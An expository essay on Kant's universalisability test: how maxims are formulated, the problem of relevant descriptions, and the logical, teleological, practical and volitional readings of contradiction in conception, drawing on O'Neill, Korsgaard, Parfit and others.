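# Kant's universalisability test and agents under empirical constraints

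## Maxims, universal laws and Kant's four examples

Kant's universalisability test is a way of judging an action by the principle behind it. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that people may act on a principle only if they could will it as a law for everyone. For instance, a borrower who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to must ask whether he could will that everyone in money trouble made such promises. Kant presented the test in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) as a statement of the supreme principle of morality. Philosophers have argued ever since about which actions fail it, and in recent decades computer scientists have tried to write it into programs.

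### Maxims and imperatives

A maxim is the principle on which an agent acts. Robert Johnson and Adam Cureton, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* (revised in 2025), break a maxim into a type of act, a type of circumstance and an end, so its form is "in circumstances C I will do A in order to achieve P". In Kant's example of the false promise, the borrower's maxim is that when he is short of money, he will borrow and promise to repay, knowing that he never will, in order to get out of trouble. Kant calls maxims subjective because they state only what a particular agent has resolved to do, whereas a practical law holds for every rational being. He adds in a footnote that reason fits a maxim to the conditions of the subject who holds it, "often its ignorance or also its inclinations". So a maxim reflects part of the agent's situation before anyone universalises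 it, as the borrower's does by applying only when he is short of money.

For Kant, an imperative is a command of reason to a will that might not obey it. A hypothetical imperative commands an action as the means to something else that the agent wills. Kant's examples include the rules a doctor follows to cure a patient and the rules a poisoner follows to kill someone, which he considers equally good purely as rules of skill. Advice about happiness is also hypothetical, though Kant doubts that it amounts to a command, since nobody can say exactly what would make them happy. A hypothetical imperative no longer applies if the agent gives up the end. Until then, the agent is bound by a principle of consistency: whoever wills an end also wills, so far as he is rational, the indispensable means to it that lie in his power. Johnson and Cureton explain that willing an end means committing oneself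 to it, so a person who only wishes for something is not irrational in failing to take the means.

A categorical imperative commands an action without reference to any further end, so it still binds people who change their plans. "You ought not to make a deceiving promise" is categorical if such a promise is wrong in itself, and hypothetical if the point is to protect your reputation. Kant also speaks of *the* categorical imperative, in the singular, because he thinks the bare idea of an unconditional command already fixes its content. We can't tell what a hypothetical imperative requires until we know its end. A categorical imperative has no such condition, so the only thing left for a maxim to conform to is the form of law as such, which is universality. This gives the Formula of Universal Law: "Act only in accordance with that maxim through which you can ..." (4:421 in the standard pagination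 of Kant's works). The derivation settles what the supreme principle of morality would be if there is one. Kant addresses whether it really binds anyone in the last part of the *Groundwork*.

A few lines later, Kant restates it: act as though your maxim "were to become through your will a universal law of nature". In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he explains why he refers to nature. The moral law is an idea of reason that nothing in experience can display, so a person judging a particular action needs a stand-in. A law of nature can serve because it too holds without exception. You ask whether you could will the action if it took place by a law of a nature "of which you were yourself a part". This last condition means that, in the imagined world, the agent lives under the law along with everyone else.

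### The test as a procedure

Following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, Johnson and Cureton set the test out in four steps:

1. State the maxim on which you propose to act, with its circumstances, act and end.
2. Universalise it, that is, turn it into a law of nature by which everyone in those circumstances acts as you propose to act.
3. Imagine the world of the universal law, which is like ours except that this law holds in it, and ask whether you can even conceive of your maxim there.
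4. If you can, ask whether you could rationally will to act on your maxim in that world.

A maxim involves a contradiction in conception if nobody can coherently conceive of it in a world where it is a universal law. It involves a contradiction in the will if people can conceive of it in such a world but cannot rationally will it. A maxim that avoids both contradictions passes the test, which shows only that acting on it is permissible.

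You "can will" a law if you can will it without contradiction, whether or not you would like it. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, points out that whether you can will a law cannot depend on personal taste, since Kant expects everyone to reach the same conclusions about duty. A will contradicts itself when it wills both something and its opposite, or wills things that together imply both. To find such a contradiction, we therefore first need some account of what a rational will is committed to.

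The false promise is the clearest illustration. Nothing in the borrower's maxim contradicts itself as it stands, and people do act on it with success. Now suppose that by a law of nature everyone who believes himself in need makes promises he does not intend to keep. Everybody in that world would know it. A prospective lender, Kant writes, would laugh at the borrower's assurance as an empty pretence. The borrower is thus trying to conceive a world in which his promise brings him money and in which, at the same time, no promise of that sort brings anyone money. (Commentators disagree on whether the contradiction is a logical impossibility, a clash with natural purposes or the defeat of the borrower's own aim.)

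### Four examples and two kinds of duty

The false promise is one of four cases to which Kant applies the law-of-nature version. In another, a man is tired of life after a series of misfortunes. His maxim is to shorten his life, out of self-love, when living longer threatens more trouble than pleasure. Kant replies that self-love is a feeling whose function is to further life, so a nature that used it to destroy life would contradict itself and could not last. The argument requires that feelings have natural functions, and Korsgaard, who defends the test in general, thinks this application does not work.

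Another of Kant's examples is a man in comfortable circumstances who would rather enjoy himself than cultivate his talent. Kant concedes that a world of such people could exist, but says that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all his faculties, because they are useful for all kinds of possible aims. Johnson and Cureton find this hard to believe, given how little time and energy anyone has. They propose repairing the argument with three premises: everyone wills their own happiness; ordinary human happiness requires that some people, oneself included, develop some talents; and rational agents will the necessary means to their ends. Anyone committed to all three cannot will a world in which nobody develops any talent.

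The remaining example is a man who is doing well and decides that other people's great hardships are no concern of his. He will not take anything from them or even envy them, but he will not help them. Kant allows that humanity could survive if this were a universal law, perhaps better than in a world where people chatter about sympathy but cheat whenever they can. But the man cannot will such a law, because he might one day need the love and sympathy of others, and his own law would leave him no hope of receiving them.

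The examples fill the four places of a scheme:

| | Toward oneself | Toward others |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect duty** (contradiction in conception) | Not to kill oneself to escape suffering | Not to make false promises |
| **Imperfect duty** (contradiction in the will) | To develop one's talents | To help others |

Perfect duties rule out a kind of act and allow no exceptions to suit a person's inclinations. Imperfect duties require a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but leave some choice about when and how far to pursue it. The man who is doing well can choose whom to help, but he may not make a policy of helping nobody.

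Kant describes this division as provisional, and Korsgaard notes that the scheme in his later *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797–98) is more intricate. Allen Wood observes, in a note to his translation of Kant, that the later book bases only one ethical duty, the duty to help others, on anything like the universal-law formula, and bases the other fifteen it lists on the worth of humanity. Wood concludes that universalising can otherwise only disqualify particular maxims and cannot establish a positive duty. The worth of humanity is the subject of the Formula of Humanity, which requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Another formula requires each person to legislate as a member of a kingdom of ends, an ideal union of rational beings under common laws. Kant considers all these formulas versions of a single law and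 recommends the universal-law version for strict moral judgement.

### The Golden Rule and bad consequences

The test resembles the Golden Rule, but Kant denies the connection in a footnote. He objects that the rule's negative form, "do not do to others what you do not want done to you", yields no duties to oneself. He adds that it yields no duty to help others, since many people would gladly go without help if that excused them from giving any, and that a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who sentences him. These problems arise because the Golden Rule accepts whatever the agent happens to wish, whereas Kant's test counts a wish only if the agent can consistently will it as law. His remark about help still raises a difficulty for him, because a person who would gladly give up help on those terms looks like a counterexample to his fourth case, unless rational willing commits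 that person to something that mere wishing does not.

The universal law is a standard for judging the maxim, not a prediction that lying will turn out badly. Kant separates whether a false promise is prudent from whether it is right. A liar may calculate that losing people's trust would harm him more than his present embarrassment, but that calculation sometimes favours the lie. Kant also says in the second *Critique* that everyone knows a person who deceives in secret does not thereby cause universal deceit. The test exposes a person making an exception of himself, as the borrower does when he relies on other people's honesty for his lie to work. Kant observes that people who break a duty do not will that their maxim become a law. They want the opposite rule to hold for everyone else and take a liberty for themselves, perhaps just this once.

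In a passage that Korsgaard quotes, John Stuart Mill complains that Kant never finds a contradiction and shows only that universal adoption would have consequences "such as no one would choose to incur". Some of Kant's wording suggests this reading. In his first discussion of the false promise, he remarks that anyone rash enough to believe the liar would repay him in kind, which does sound like an unwelcome result. Korsgaard answers that on Mill's reading Kant's talk of contradiction makes no sense. One could give it a sense by defining a rational being as one that opposes bad consequences, but then Kant would be assuming the link between reason and morality that he sets out to prove. Her answer seems right, but the test still involves causal reasoning, because somebody has to work out what lenders would do in the imagined world.

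### Where facts enter

That sort of reasoning seems to conflict with what Kant says about the source of morality. He locates the ground of obligation "a priori solely in concepts of pure reason", that is, in reason independently of experience, and not in human nature or the circumstances of the world. People can learn from experience how others act and what usually benefits them, but not what they must do regardless of what they want. Kant thinks that the command not to lie would also bind rational beings who were not human. In the same passage, though, he says that moral laws require "a power of judgment sharpened through experience" to distinguish the cases to which they apply, and later that morality "needs anthropology for its application to human beings". He compares the relation between morality and its application to that between pure and applied mathematics.

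Kant's four examples suggest that applying the universalisability test requires experience of the world, although at times he writes as if it required hardly any. He says, for instance, that a person who knows nothing of the ways of the world can settle the matter of the false promise by asking a single question. But each example depends on background facts, the non-moral statements that a person has to assume before the test yields a verdict: lenders learn from broken promises, self-love serves survival, happiness requires developed talents, and anyone may one day need help. Pure reason does not supply these facts, and the argument against refusing help would fail for a creature that could never fall into need.

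Elizondo, in *Taking Metaphysics Seriously*, reconciles the two sides by distinguishing the supreme principle, which is wholly pure, from the particular duties of human beings, which are partly empirical because they rest on features of human nature such as material dependence. He cites Kant's remark in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that we must often consider "the particular nature of human beings, which is cognized only by experience". The principle stays pure because such facts play no part in justifying it. Elizondo also reaches a conclusion less favourable to the test: Kant properly arrives at particular duties by working out what the ends of any rational being amount to for humans, not by running maxims through a procedure. Johnson and Cureton mention another possibility, that Kant relies on a priori models of human beings without claiming that these models describe us accurately.

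Either way, these are facts about human beings in general. Everyone who applies the test can assume them, so they do not threaten its universality. Wealth, need and power, however, vary from one agent to the next, and they are already present in Kant's own cases: the borrower is in distress, the idler is comfortable, and the man who refuses to help is prospering. If the verdict depends on such facts, two people may test the same maxim and get different answers. If it does not, a defender of Kant has to explain why the test may take account of human neediness but not of a particular person's security. The Frankfurt School philosopher Max Horkheimer reread all four examples in light of the divisions of class society.

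A further difficulty is that the test imagines a world in which everyone complies with the universal law, but Kant admits that a person who follows the moral law "cannot for that reason count on everyone else's being faithful" to it. He holds that the law remains in full force regardless. Whether he is right, and whether the test can give one answer to agents who differ in resources, compete for the same things and cannot rely on one another, depends on how each step of the test is carried out, starting with how much of an agent's situation belongs in the maxim.

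## What goes into the maxim

Before anyone can universalise a maxim, somebody has to put the act into words. Suppose a hungry man takes a loaf from a baker's shop without paying. He could state his principle as "steal when it benefits me", as "take food when I would otherwise starve" or as "take bread from this shop on a Tuesday". All three fit what he does, but they do not all get the same result from the universalisability test.

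"Steal when it benefits me" fails on Kant's own reasoning. The philosopher Derek Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, quotes Kant's lectures on this point: if everyone took other people's belongings, "mine and thine would be altogether at an end", because a third party would take from the thief whatever he had stolen. (Parfit doubts that property would vanish if people stole only when it benefited them.) "Take food when I would otherwise starve" probably passes. Where starvation is rare, bakers could live with such a law, and the man could accept that other starving people might take bread from him. In a famine it might fail, because the shops would soon be empty or shut. "Take bread from this shop on a Tuesday" would leave property in general intact, but the baker would start closing on Tuesdays and the man would get no bread. He can avoid that result by adding his grey coat,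 his limp and the last rye loaf on the shelf to his maxim, which then applies to hardly anyone but him, so making it a universal law changes nothing.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised this difficulty in 1958. She complained that it never occurred to Kant, a strict opponent of lying, that "a lie could be relevantly described as anything but just a lie". O'Neill quotes this remark at the start of her reply in *Acting on Principle*. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house to kill a group of Nazis. One can truly say that he is moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the inhabitants. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, notes that everyone could move their arms without contradiction, but thinks a universal law of poisoning the inhabitants would produce one.

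Philosophers call this the problem of relevant descriptions. Timmons says in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* that to solve it, Kant needs a principled account of which features of an act bear on its rightness and so belong in the maxim. Some philosophers exclude proper names and words like "this" from maxims on purely formal grounds, which would remove "this shop". But the man can replace it with "a corner shop with a green door, opposite a church", which uses only general terms and may pick out the same place.

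### Tailored maxims and harmless maxims

Without such an account, the test makes errors in both directions. It passes tailored maxims that it should reject. Parfit's later book *On What Matters*, quoted in the blog post *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010), gives the example of a thief who takes the wallet of a woman who is wearing white, has strawberries to eat and has just reached the end of Spinoza's *Ethics*. We are to suppose, unrealistically, that his maxim is to act in precisely this way whenever he can. He can will this maxim as a universal law, because nobody else is ever likely to have the chance to follow it. Parfit calls this the rarity objection.

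The test also rejects harmless maxims. Parfit mentions "never take the first slice" and the rule of stopping on a narrow road until the other car has passed. If everyone followed these, cakes would go uneaten and drivers who met would both wait for ever. He adds the more serious case of a person who has no children in order to have more time and energy to work for humanity's future. If everyone did the same, humanity would die out, which would defeat the person's purpose.

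The harmless maxims can pass the test if they are worded more carefully. For example, the driver could resolve to let the other car go first unless its driver is already waiting for him. However, he adds this exception because he already believes that his courtesy is innocent, and the wallet thief uses the same technique. Allowing such detail in maxims therefore clears the thief as well as the polite drivers, but removing it to catch the thief condemns more of those drivers.

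### The maxim the agent really acts on

In *Acting on Principle* (1975), O'Neill argued that Kant had already solved this problem, because the principle to test is the one on which the agent acts or proposes to act. An ordinary thief would also have taken the wallet from a woman in blue, so the white dress is not part of his maxim. The hungry man's need belongs in his maxim if he would have paid for the loaf had he had any money. If he would have taken it anyway, his maxim is "steal when it benefits me" and his hunger is a pretext. Two men who outwardly do the same thing may therefore get different verdicts, which is not a problem for a theory that judges acts by their maxims.

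This rules out most tailored maxims, but not the peculiar maxim of Parfit's thief, because the example stipulates that he really holds it. A Kantian can reply that there are no such people, but Kant meant his principle to hold for every possible rational being.

Honest mistakes are harder to handle. Suppose the hungry man sincerely believes he will starve unless he takes the loaf, because he has never bothered to find out that a church across the road hands out free soup. His actual maxim passes the test, even though he did not need the loaf. O'Neill accepted this consequence. She distinguished the context of action, in which a person has to decide with the beliefs he has, from the context of assessment, in which someone with better information judges the act. Kant's theory, she concluded, "tells us how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right".

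Timmons sees this as a major retreat, because people look to a moral theory to find out which acts really are right. He also doubts that O'Neill can maintain this position. She recommends that people examine their maxims for ignorance, bias and self-deception before acting on them, but not all ignorance matters. The hungry man need not know what happens in his nervous system when he reaches for the loaf, though he ought to know about the soup. To tell these two kinds of ignorance apart, he needs the view he originally lacked about which facts are morally relevant.

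### Underlying intentions

O'Neill's later essay *Consistency in action* (1985) instead treats a maxim as the principle underlying a person's more specific intentions, which are ways of carrying it out in a particular setting. The hungry man intends to enter the shop, reach for the nearest loaf and leave before the baker turns round, but he would have taken cheese if the shop had sold only cheese. His maxim leaves out the loaf, the shop and the day of the week, and is something like "get food however I can when I am starving".

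*O'Neill and Kant on Rational Willing* (2012), a commentary on the essay, argues that this account defeats "maxim-fiddling", since people can fiddle only with descriptions of outward acts or specific policies, which are the wrong things to test. The account also helps with harmless maxims. Waiting for the other car is one way of being considerate, and everyone can be considerate without blocking the roads.

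It is hard to say which of an agent's intentions is the underlying one. Timmons objects that maxims may be more or less general and that O'Neill gives no clear way to choose the right level. The hungry man takes the loaf in order to eat, he eats in order to stay alive, and perhaps he stays alive as part of a general policy of putting himself first. "Stay alive" passes the test easily, while "put myself first, whoever it harms" seems likely to fail. He cannot always settle the matter by introspection. The 2012 commentary concedes that an agent may not be able to state his maxim when pressed, and that observers have to infer it from the pattern of his actions over time.

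O'Neill's account also changes what the test is for. In a passage that *Reading Onora O'Neill* reproduces, she writes that the categorical imperative primarily distinguishes acts that have moral worth from acts that lack it, rather than right from wrong in the sense that concerns the outward features of acts. An act's moral worth is the credit it earns from the principle behind it. Someone still has to settle afterwards whether the baker has a legitimate complaint.

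Some commentators hold instead that a maxim fails when its universal adoption would defeat the agent's purpose, and they claim that this reading also settles which description to use. *Maxims and Practical Contradictions* argues that it does not. One reason to doubt this claim is that purposes have as many descriptions as acts do: the man wants to eat, to eat without paying, and to eat this loaf.

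### Herman's rules of moral salience

Barbara Herman, in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), holds that people come to the test already able to see which features of a situation deserve moral attention, an ability she attributes to "rules of moral salience". As Tsu (2020) explains in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, a person notices the features that the rules pick out (such as lying, stealing or helping someone), words a maxim in terms of those features, universalises it and then judges the act. According to Vaccarino Bremner, Herman insists that the rules are "not themselves moral rules", since they make people notice stealing but do not forbid it. People acquire the rules through upbringing and moral training, so they can differ from one culture to another.

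In the baker's shop, a person with an ordinary upbringing would notice that the loaf belongs to someone else and that the man is starving, and would ignore the day of the week. So the maxim to test is "take another person's food without paying when I would otherwise starve".

Tsu objects that no finite list of rules could cover every feature that might matter. Doing something on a Tuesday becomes morally salient if a friend who died saving your life is being buried that day, as does wearing yellow shoelaces if you have promised your girlfriend to wear them. Herman could answer that the shoelaces matter only because of the promise, which is on her list. Tsu replies that a person may be fully committed to keeping promises and still fail to notice the shoelaces after a long day's work. That seems to show only that people who know the rules sometimes overlook what falls under them, not that the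 maxim needs a feature the rules cannot explain.

A more serious worry is that Herman's rules presuppose the moral knowledge that the test was meant to supply. R. M. Hare, whom Timmons quotes, held that "we are already in the moral business" when we decide which features of a situation are morally relevant, except for a few features that we can exclude on formal grounds. To call a feature relevant is to make the moral claim that it counts for or against the act. Herman's rules are not formal, so Hare's point applies to them.

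The test is not entirely circular, though. A person can know that hunger and ownership both matter without knowing whether a starving man may take a loaf, so the test still has something to decide. But it cannot correct a bad list of what matters. If a society taught its children to notice property and ignore hunger, its members would honestly word the man's maxim as "take what belongs to someone else". The maxim would fail, and nothing in the test would reveal that they had left out his hunger.

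Herman tries to give the rules a firmer basis than custom by tracing them to what Kant calls the "fact of reason", our consciousness that the moral law binds us. She thinks this consciousness directs our attention to the conditions of moral agency. Vaccarino Bremner finds little support for this in Kant, because the passage on the fact of reason leads straight into the Formula of Universal Law. If the moral law in that passage is that formula, it cannot independently determine what people should put into the maxims they test by it.

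Timmons prefers to use the Formula of Humanity to decide which features of an act are relevant, and Tsu reads Herman's list as depending on that formula too. On Timmons's view, an act is ultimately right or wrong because of its effect on humanity, by which he means people's rational capacities and the human tendencies that support them. The duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals* then serve as a partial list of relevant descriptions. For example, the fact that an act is a lie always counts against it, though Timmons thinks it may not always be decisive. The universal-law test becomes a procedure for deciding what to do, and it is reliable only when the maxim contains all and only the relevant features. This keeps the moral knowledge inside Kant's theory, but a person who doesn't understand what respect for humanity requires cannot start the test. Programs that test maxims by logical proof avoid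 having to select the relevant features only because a person gives them a maxim that is already in words.

O'Neill later rejected the whole approach, arguing, as Vaccarino Bremner reports, that salience is a concern for spectators. A person deciding what to do cannot inspect the features of an act that does not exist yet, and noticing that someone is bullying a colleague still leaves open whether to intervene. Vaccarino Bremner answers that the description goes a long way towards settling that question, since to see the scene as bullying and not as teasing is already to see a reason to step in. She suggests that people could revise the maxims they grew up with, when they meet a feature those maxims leave out, by using what Kant calls reflective judgement. This is the ability to find a general concept for a particular case that fits none of the concepts a person already has. It gives the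 imagined society a way to discover hunger, but she places that discovery outside the categorical imperative.

### Maxims that cover both right and wrong acts

Parfit raises a problem that would remain even if we always knew the agent's maxim. He imagines an egoist with a single policy, "do whatever would be best for me". The egoist cannot rationally will that everyone adopt this policy, since he would suffer from other people's egoism, so his maxim fails the test. Kant's formula then implies that he acts wrongly whatever he does. He acts wrongly when he steals, and also when he keeps a promise or saves a drowning child in hope of a reward. Parfit finds this unacceptable because saving the child is not wrong.

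Parfit's other example is Kant himself, who accepted the maxim "never lie" and held that a person must not lie even to a would-be murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Parfit argues that Kant could not rationally will that nobody ever tell such a lie. If so, the maxim fails the test, and Kant acted wrongly every time he told the truth because of it. Kant would reply that he could will this, but many present-day Kantians cannot give that reply because they think lying to the murderer is permissible.

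Parfit calls such maxims mixed. Acting on a mixed maxim is sometimes wrong, but often permissible or even right. A sadist's maxim of torturing others for amusement, by contrast, is wholly bad, and nobody should ever act on it. According to Parfit, Kant confuses maxims that people should not always act on with maxims that they should never act on.

Some Kantians reply that an act can be wrong without being contrary to duty. On their view, the egoist's rescue is wrong because of the principle behind it, but duty still requires it. Parfit responds that Kant does not draw this distinction and often claims that his formula shows which acts are contrary to duty. A practical objection is that the egoist would be acting on the same maxim whether he jumped in or walked away, so the test condemns both acts and gives him no reason to prefer the rescue. A Kantian can say that he should save the child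 on a better maxim. That is good advice, but it presupposes that he should save the child.

O'Neill's later reading handles the egoist better. If the test measures moral worth, a rescue done for a reward should fail it. But this reading makes Parfit's objection harder to avoid for anyone who wants the test to judge acts. The egoist's rescue would pass under the narrower maxim "rescue a drowning child in the hope of a reward", which everyone could follow with good results, but the doctrine of underlying intentions rules out testing that maxim because it is only one application of his egoism. A general maxim excludes irrelevant details such as the wallet thief's strawberries, but it also covers more acts, and so is more likely to be mixed.

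Parfit proposes testing what the agent is intentionally doing instead of the agent's policy. An act would be wrong unless we could rationally will that everyone do what the agent is intentionally doing. This includes what the agent means to achieve and the other morally relevant effects he foresees, but usually not the policy behind the act. The egoist intentionally saves a child, so his act is permissible, though Parfit agrees with Kant that it has no moral worth. The test also gives the same result for two merchants who never cheat their customers, one out of duty and the other to protect his profits. Parfit notes that some of Kant's own maxims already take this form, such as "shorten my life to avoid suffering", which describes an act and its aim rather than a policy.

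The proposal deals with the egoist and Kant's truthfulness. It helps less with the original problem, because Parfit still speaks of "the morally relevant description" of an act. The wallet thief knows that his victim is wearing a white dress, and if he chose her for that reason, her dress is part of what he is intentionally doing. We can leave the dress out of the description only by judging that the colour of a victim's clothes does not matter morally.

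### Poverty and dependence as circumstances

The disputed feature of the hungry man's case is his poverty, which would go into the "in circumstances C" part of his maxim. The borrower's maxim shows that Kant has no general objection to including such facts. Timmons points to another example in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant asks whether a person ought to economise on food or only on external things, and whether in old age or already in youth. A person's stage of life matters to a maxim of thrift, even if it is irrelevant to most other maxims.

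There is a stronger case for including a lack of alternatives in the maxim, because "ought" implies "can". In Timmons's example, a man in a wheelchair does no wrong by failing to save a drowning child whom an able-bodied bystander could have reached. Likewise, nobody can blame a penniless man for not buying the loaf. But he could have left it on the shelf and gone hungry, so this principle does not show that he may take it.

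The Formula of Humanity gives a better reason to include the man's hunger, since starvation threatens his capacity to act at all. The formula also protects the baker. Parfit observes that someone robbed by a much poorer person might share the robber's aim and be willing to give him what he steals, but Kant could still object that nobody can rationally consent to being forced. If Timmons is right about relevance, the maxim should mention both the man's hunger and the baker's lack of consent.

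If the hungry man leaves his poverty out of his maxim, he shares the well-fed shoplifter's maxim, "take goods without paying when it benefits me", and both fail the test. The same rule then binds both men, although by following it one goes without a luxury and the other may die. If he includes his poverty, the resulting law applies only to people who are starving, just as "care for my children", in Parfit's example, applies only to parents. The shoplifter then can't use the hungry man's maxim to justify his own theft.

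However, a maxim that mentions a disadvantage can still fail the test. The borrower's maxim includes his need, yet his false promise fails. Dependence can even make a maxim more likely to fail. Suppose a live-in housekeeper would lose her home if she admitted breaking a vase, and her maxim is to lie to an employer when she would lose her livelihood by telling the truth. Her dependence explains the lie and perhaps excuses it, but if every dependent employee acted on this maxim, employers would know when to expect a lie and would stop believing them on exactly those occasions.

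A rich man can also put his position into the circumstances clause. He may adopt the maxim of giving nothing to the poor, and he can apparently will that all rich people do the same, since he is not asking them for anything. Parfit considers rewording the maxim as "give nothing to those whose financial position is the opposite of mine", so that the law would also have poor people giving nothing to the rich. The rich could happily will that too, because the poor have nothing to give. Kant's argument about refusing help applies to such a man only if he could lose his money, since he would then live under a law by which no rich person helped him.

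## Contradiction in conception: acts that would fail if everyone did them

Once a maxim is in words, the next step is to ask whether it could be a universal law. Even Parfit, who thinks this part of the test does not work, treats the false promise as Kant's best example of it. In the imagined world, everyone who is short of money makes such promises and everyone knows it, so lenders believe none of them and nobody gets any money. A world in which nobody lends to the desperate is quite possible, so commentators disagree about where the contradiction lies. Korsgaard distinguished logical, teleological and practical interpretations, and Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, added a volitional one. All four rule out the false promise, but they give different results for other acts, above all for killing.

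No version of the test implies that the liar himself is illogical. Korsgaard points out that Kant does not claim immoral conduct is contradictory, and that a contradiction in the universalised maxim would not show one in the maxim itself. In her view, universalising tests whether the agent's reason is sufficient. If being short of money is a good enough reason for the borrower to lie, it is a good enough reason for anyone else in his position.

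### The logical reading: the practice disappears

On the logical reading, the universalised act is inconceivable. A person can only make a promise to someone who might accept it. If lenders never accept promises from people in need, those people cannot make them promises, yet under the universalised law they all do. Korsgaard thinks it is clearer to say that the practice of promising repayment would have died out because people broke its rules too often. We would then be imagining many people making false promises in a world where promises do not exist.

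This fits Kant's language well, since he says that immoral maxims destroy themselves when they become laws and that we cannot even think of them as laws. It also covers other acts that depend on a practice while breaking its rules. In *The Contradictions*, McCarty (2017) gives an example where the impossibility is even clearer. Not everyone can own slaves, because every slave would then have to own slaves too.

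The logical reading has trouble ruling out violence. Paul Dietrichson, who defended a version of it, considered a woman whose maxim is to kill any baby she bears that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard objects that this maxim gives no reason for the killing, so she substitutes the maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. A world in which all parents did this would be horrible but possible. Korsgaard explains the difference by distinguishing conventional actions, such as promising, from natural ones, such as killing. People can make promises only as long as enough of them keep up the convention, but killing requires only the laws of nature, so it remains possible however often people do it.

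Dietrichson's solution was that the mother can conceive of her maxim as a law but cannot will it. Korsgaard replies that on the scheme in the *Groundwork* this would make the duty not to kill merely imperfect, as if the mother had some choice about how far to observe it. In Kant's later division of duties, those that rest on the ends a person ought to have are duties of virtue, which nobody can enforce, but a state may rightly use force to prevent a murder. Korsgaard concludes that murder has to fail at the stage of conception.

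### The teleological reading: a natural purpose is defeated

On the teleological reading, the imagined world is a system in which instincts and types of action have purposes. The purpose of promising, for example, is to create trust so that people can cooperate. If everyone in need made false promises, promising would no longer be the best means to that purpose, and this is the contradiction. It arises even if the practice survives, so the reading seems well suited to natural actions, which never disappear. Kant's argument against suicide has this form, because it relies on the claim that the purpose of self-love is to further life.

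McCarty thinks this reading may deal with violence better than the logical and practical ones. A person who kills for convenience puts human happiness above human life. Kant argued earlier in the *Groundwork* that nature would not have given us reason if happiness were the ultimate end of our existence. So a law of killing for convenience would not fit the system of nature as Kant conceives it. McCarty admits that the reading needs much more work before it is credible.

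One weakness is that universalising seems unnecessary here, because if it is wrong to use self-love against its natural purpose, it is already wrong when one man does it. Korsgaard's main objection is that the agent need not care about the purpose. The man who is tired of life does not intend to use his instinct for self-preservation, and he can consistently will that the instinct and its purpose both disappear. Likewise, the borrower wants money and may not care whether promises in general create trust.

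H. J. Paton, the main defender of the teleological reading, had a version that avoids part of this problem. He held that a rational will aims at a systematic harmony among human purposes, which a rational agent could hardly be indifferent to. However, Paton conceded that to condemn the false promise he also had to assume that promises, and the confidence they create, are essential to this harmony. A borrower who doubts this assumption could will a world without promises.

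### The practical reading: the act no longer works

Korsgaard favours the practical reading, on which the contradiction involves the agent's own purpose. The borrower makes his promise to get money, but in the imagined world such promises get nobody any money. So by willing the law he wills the frustration of his own purpose. The contradiction arises whether or not promises still exist in that world, as long as they no longer work. This reading also doesn't have to assume that trust is valuable, because the purpose that matters is already in the maxim.

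She suggests imagining that the proposed act is the standard way to achieve its purpose. A maxim fails if the act works only because it is an exception. A candidate who cheats in an entrance examination gets a place because the school relies on the results, and it would not rely on them if all candidates cheated. On this reading, the test detects a kind of unfairness, in which a person gains by breaking a rule because others keep it.

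Korsgaard argues that this is a contradiction in more than a loose sense. For Kant, willing an end means seeing oneself as the cause that will bring it about, which already involves the thought of using some means. He therefore thinks it is true by definition that a rational person who wills an end wills the necessary means. The borrower relies on the advice "if you want ready cash, make a false promise" when he chooses his maxim, but when he wills it as a law he wills a world in which that advice is false. Researchers who want programs to test maxims have since formalised this reading.

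The practical reading also applies to some natural actions. Suppose a man is second in line for a job and thinks of murdering the successful candidate. Murder would still be possible if everyone did this, but his purpose is to have the job. If murder were the standard way of getting jobs, he would be the next victim as soon as he got it. Korsgaard generalises the point using Mill's argument that no good is worth much to us without security. To want something is to want to be secure in having it, and a universal law of violence would take that security away. She treats theft in the same way. The thief wants to have the thing when he wants it, but nobody could count on this if everyone simply took what they wanted.

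McCarty objects that jobs are a matter of convention, so the example isn't really a natural action. He says that no practical contradiction arises if everyone kills whoever has some natural object they want. This seems right for some objects but not for others. If a man kills the occupant of a dry cave in order to live there, the law exposes him to the next person who wants the cave. If he kills for a handful of berries and eats them on the spot, the law does not deprive him of the berries. The hungry man in the baker's shop is like the berry eater because he needs to possess his loaf only long enough to eat it. Korsgaard's argument about theft therefore works best against thieves who want to keep what they steal.

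Korsgaard acknowledges that killing out of revenge or hatred passes her version of the test. The killer wants an immediate result, which he would still get if everyone acted as he does. His own survival is a separate aim, not a condition of getting revenge, and an argument that relied on it would clear any avenger who didn't mind dying. The maxim of suicide passes too, because other people's suicides do not prevent a man from ending his own misery. She points out that the Formula of Humanity easily condemns the vengeful killer. She thinks Kant framed the universal-law test around the ordinary temptation to make an exception of oneself, and that it is less suited to crimes of hatred or despair.

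*Maxims and Practical Contradictions* argues that wherever the practical reading finds a contradiction in breaking a perfect duty, the logical reading finds one too. It concludes that interpreters should prefer the logical reading because it fits Kant's text better. The man in the cave looks like a counterexample, provided that wanting the cave includes wanting to keep it. Other critics object that the practical reading models contradictions in conception on contradictions in the will, and so cannot clearly separate the two. They also think it departs from Kant's own idea of universality, and they propose a revised logical reading to cover the examples it misses.

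### The volitional reading: willing the maxim and the law together

Kleingeld's reading depends on the phrase "at the same time" in Kant's formula, which commentators usually omit when restating it. She takes it to mean that a person must be able to will a maxim as his own and simultaneously will it as a law for everyone. On her reading, the contradiction in an immoral maxim lies between these two acts of will, not within the imagined world.

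The borrower who makes a false promise wills that he get money by lying. If everyone in need did the same, nobody could get money this way. So if he wills that everyone in need do it, he also wills that nobody get money this way, himself included. He therefore wills something and its opposite. Kleingeld compares him to a person who wills that he eat chocolate and also that nobody eat chocolate. It would be consistent to will that nobody *else* eat chocolate, and a liar normally wants this kind of exception for himself.

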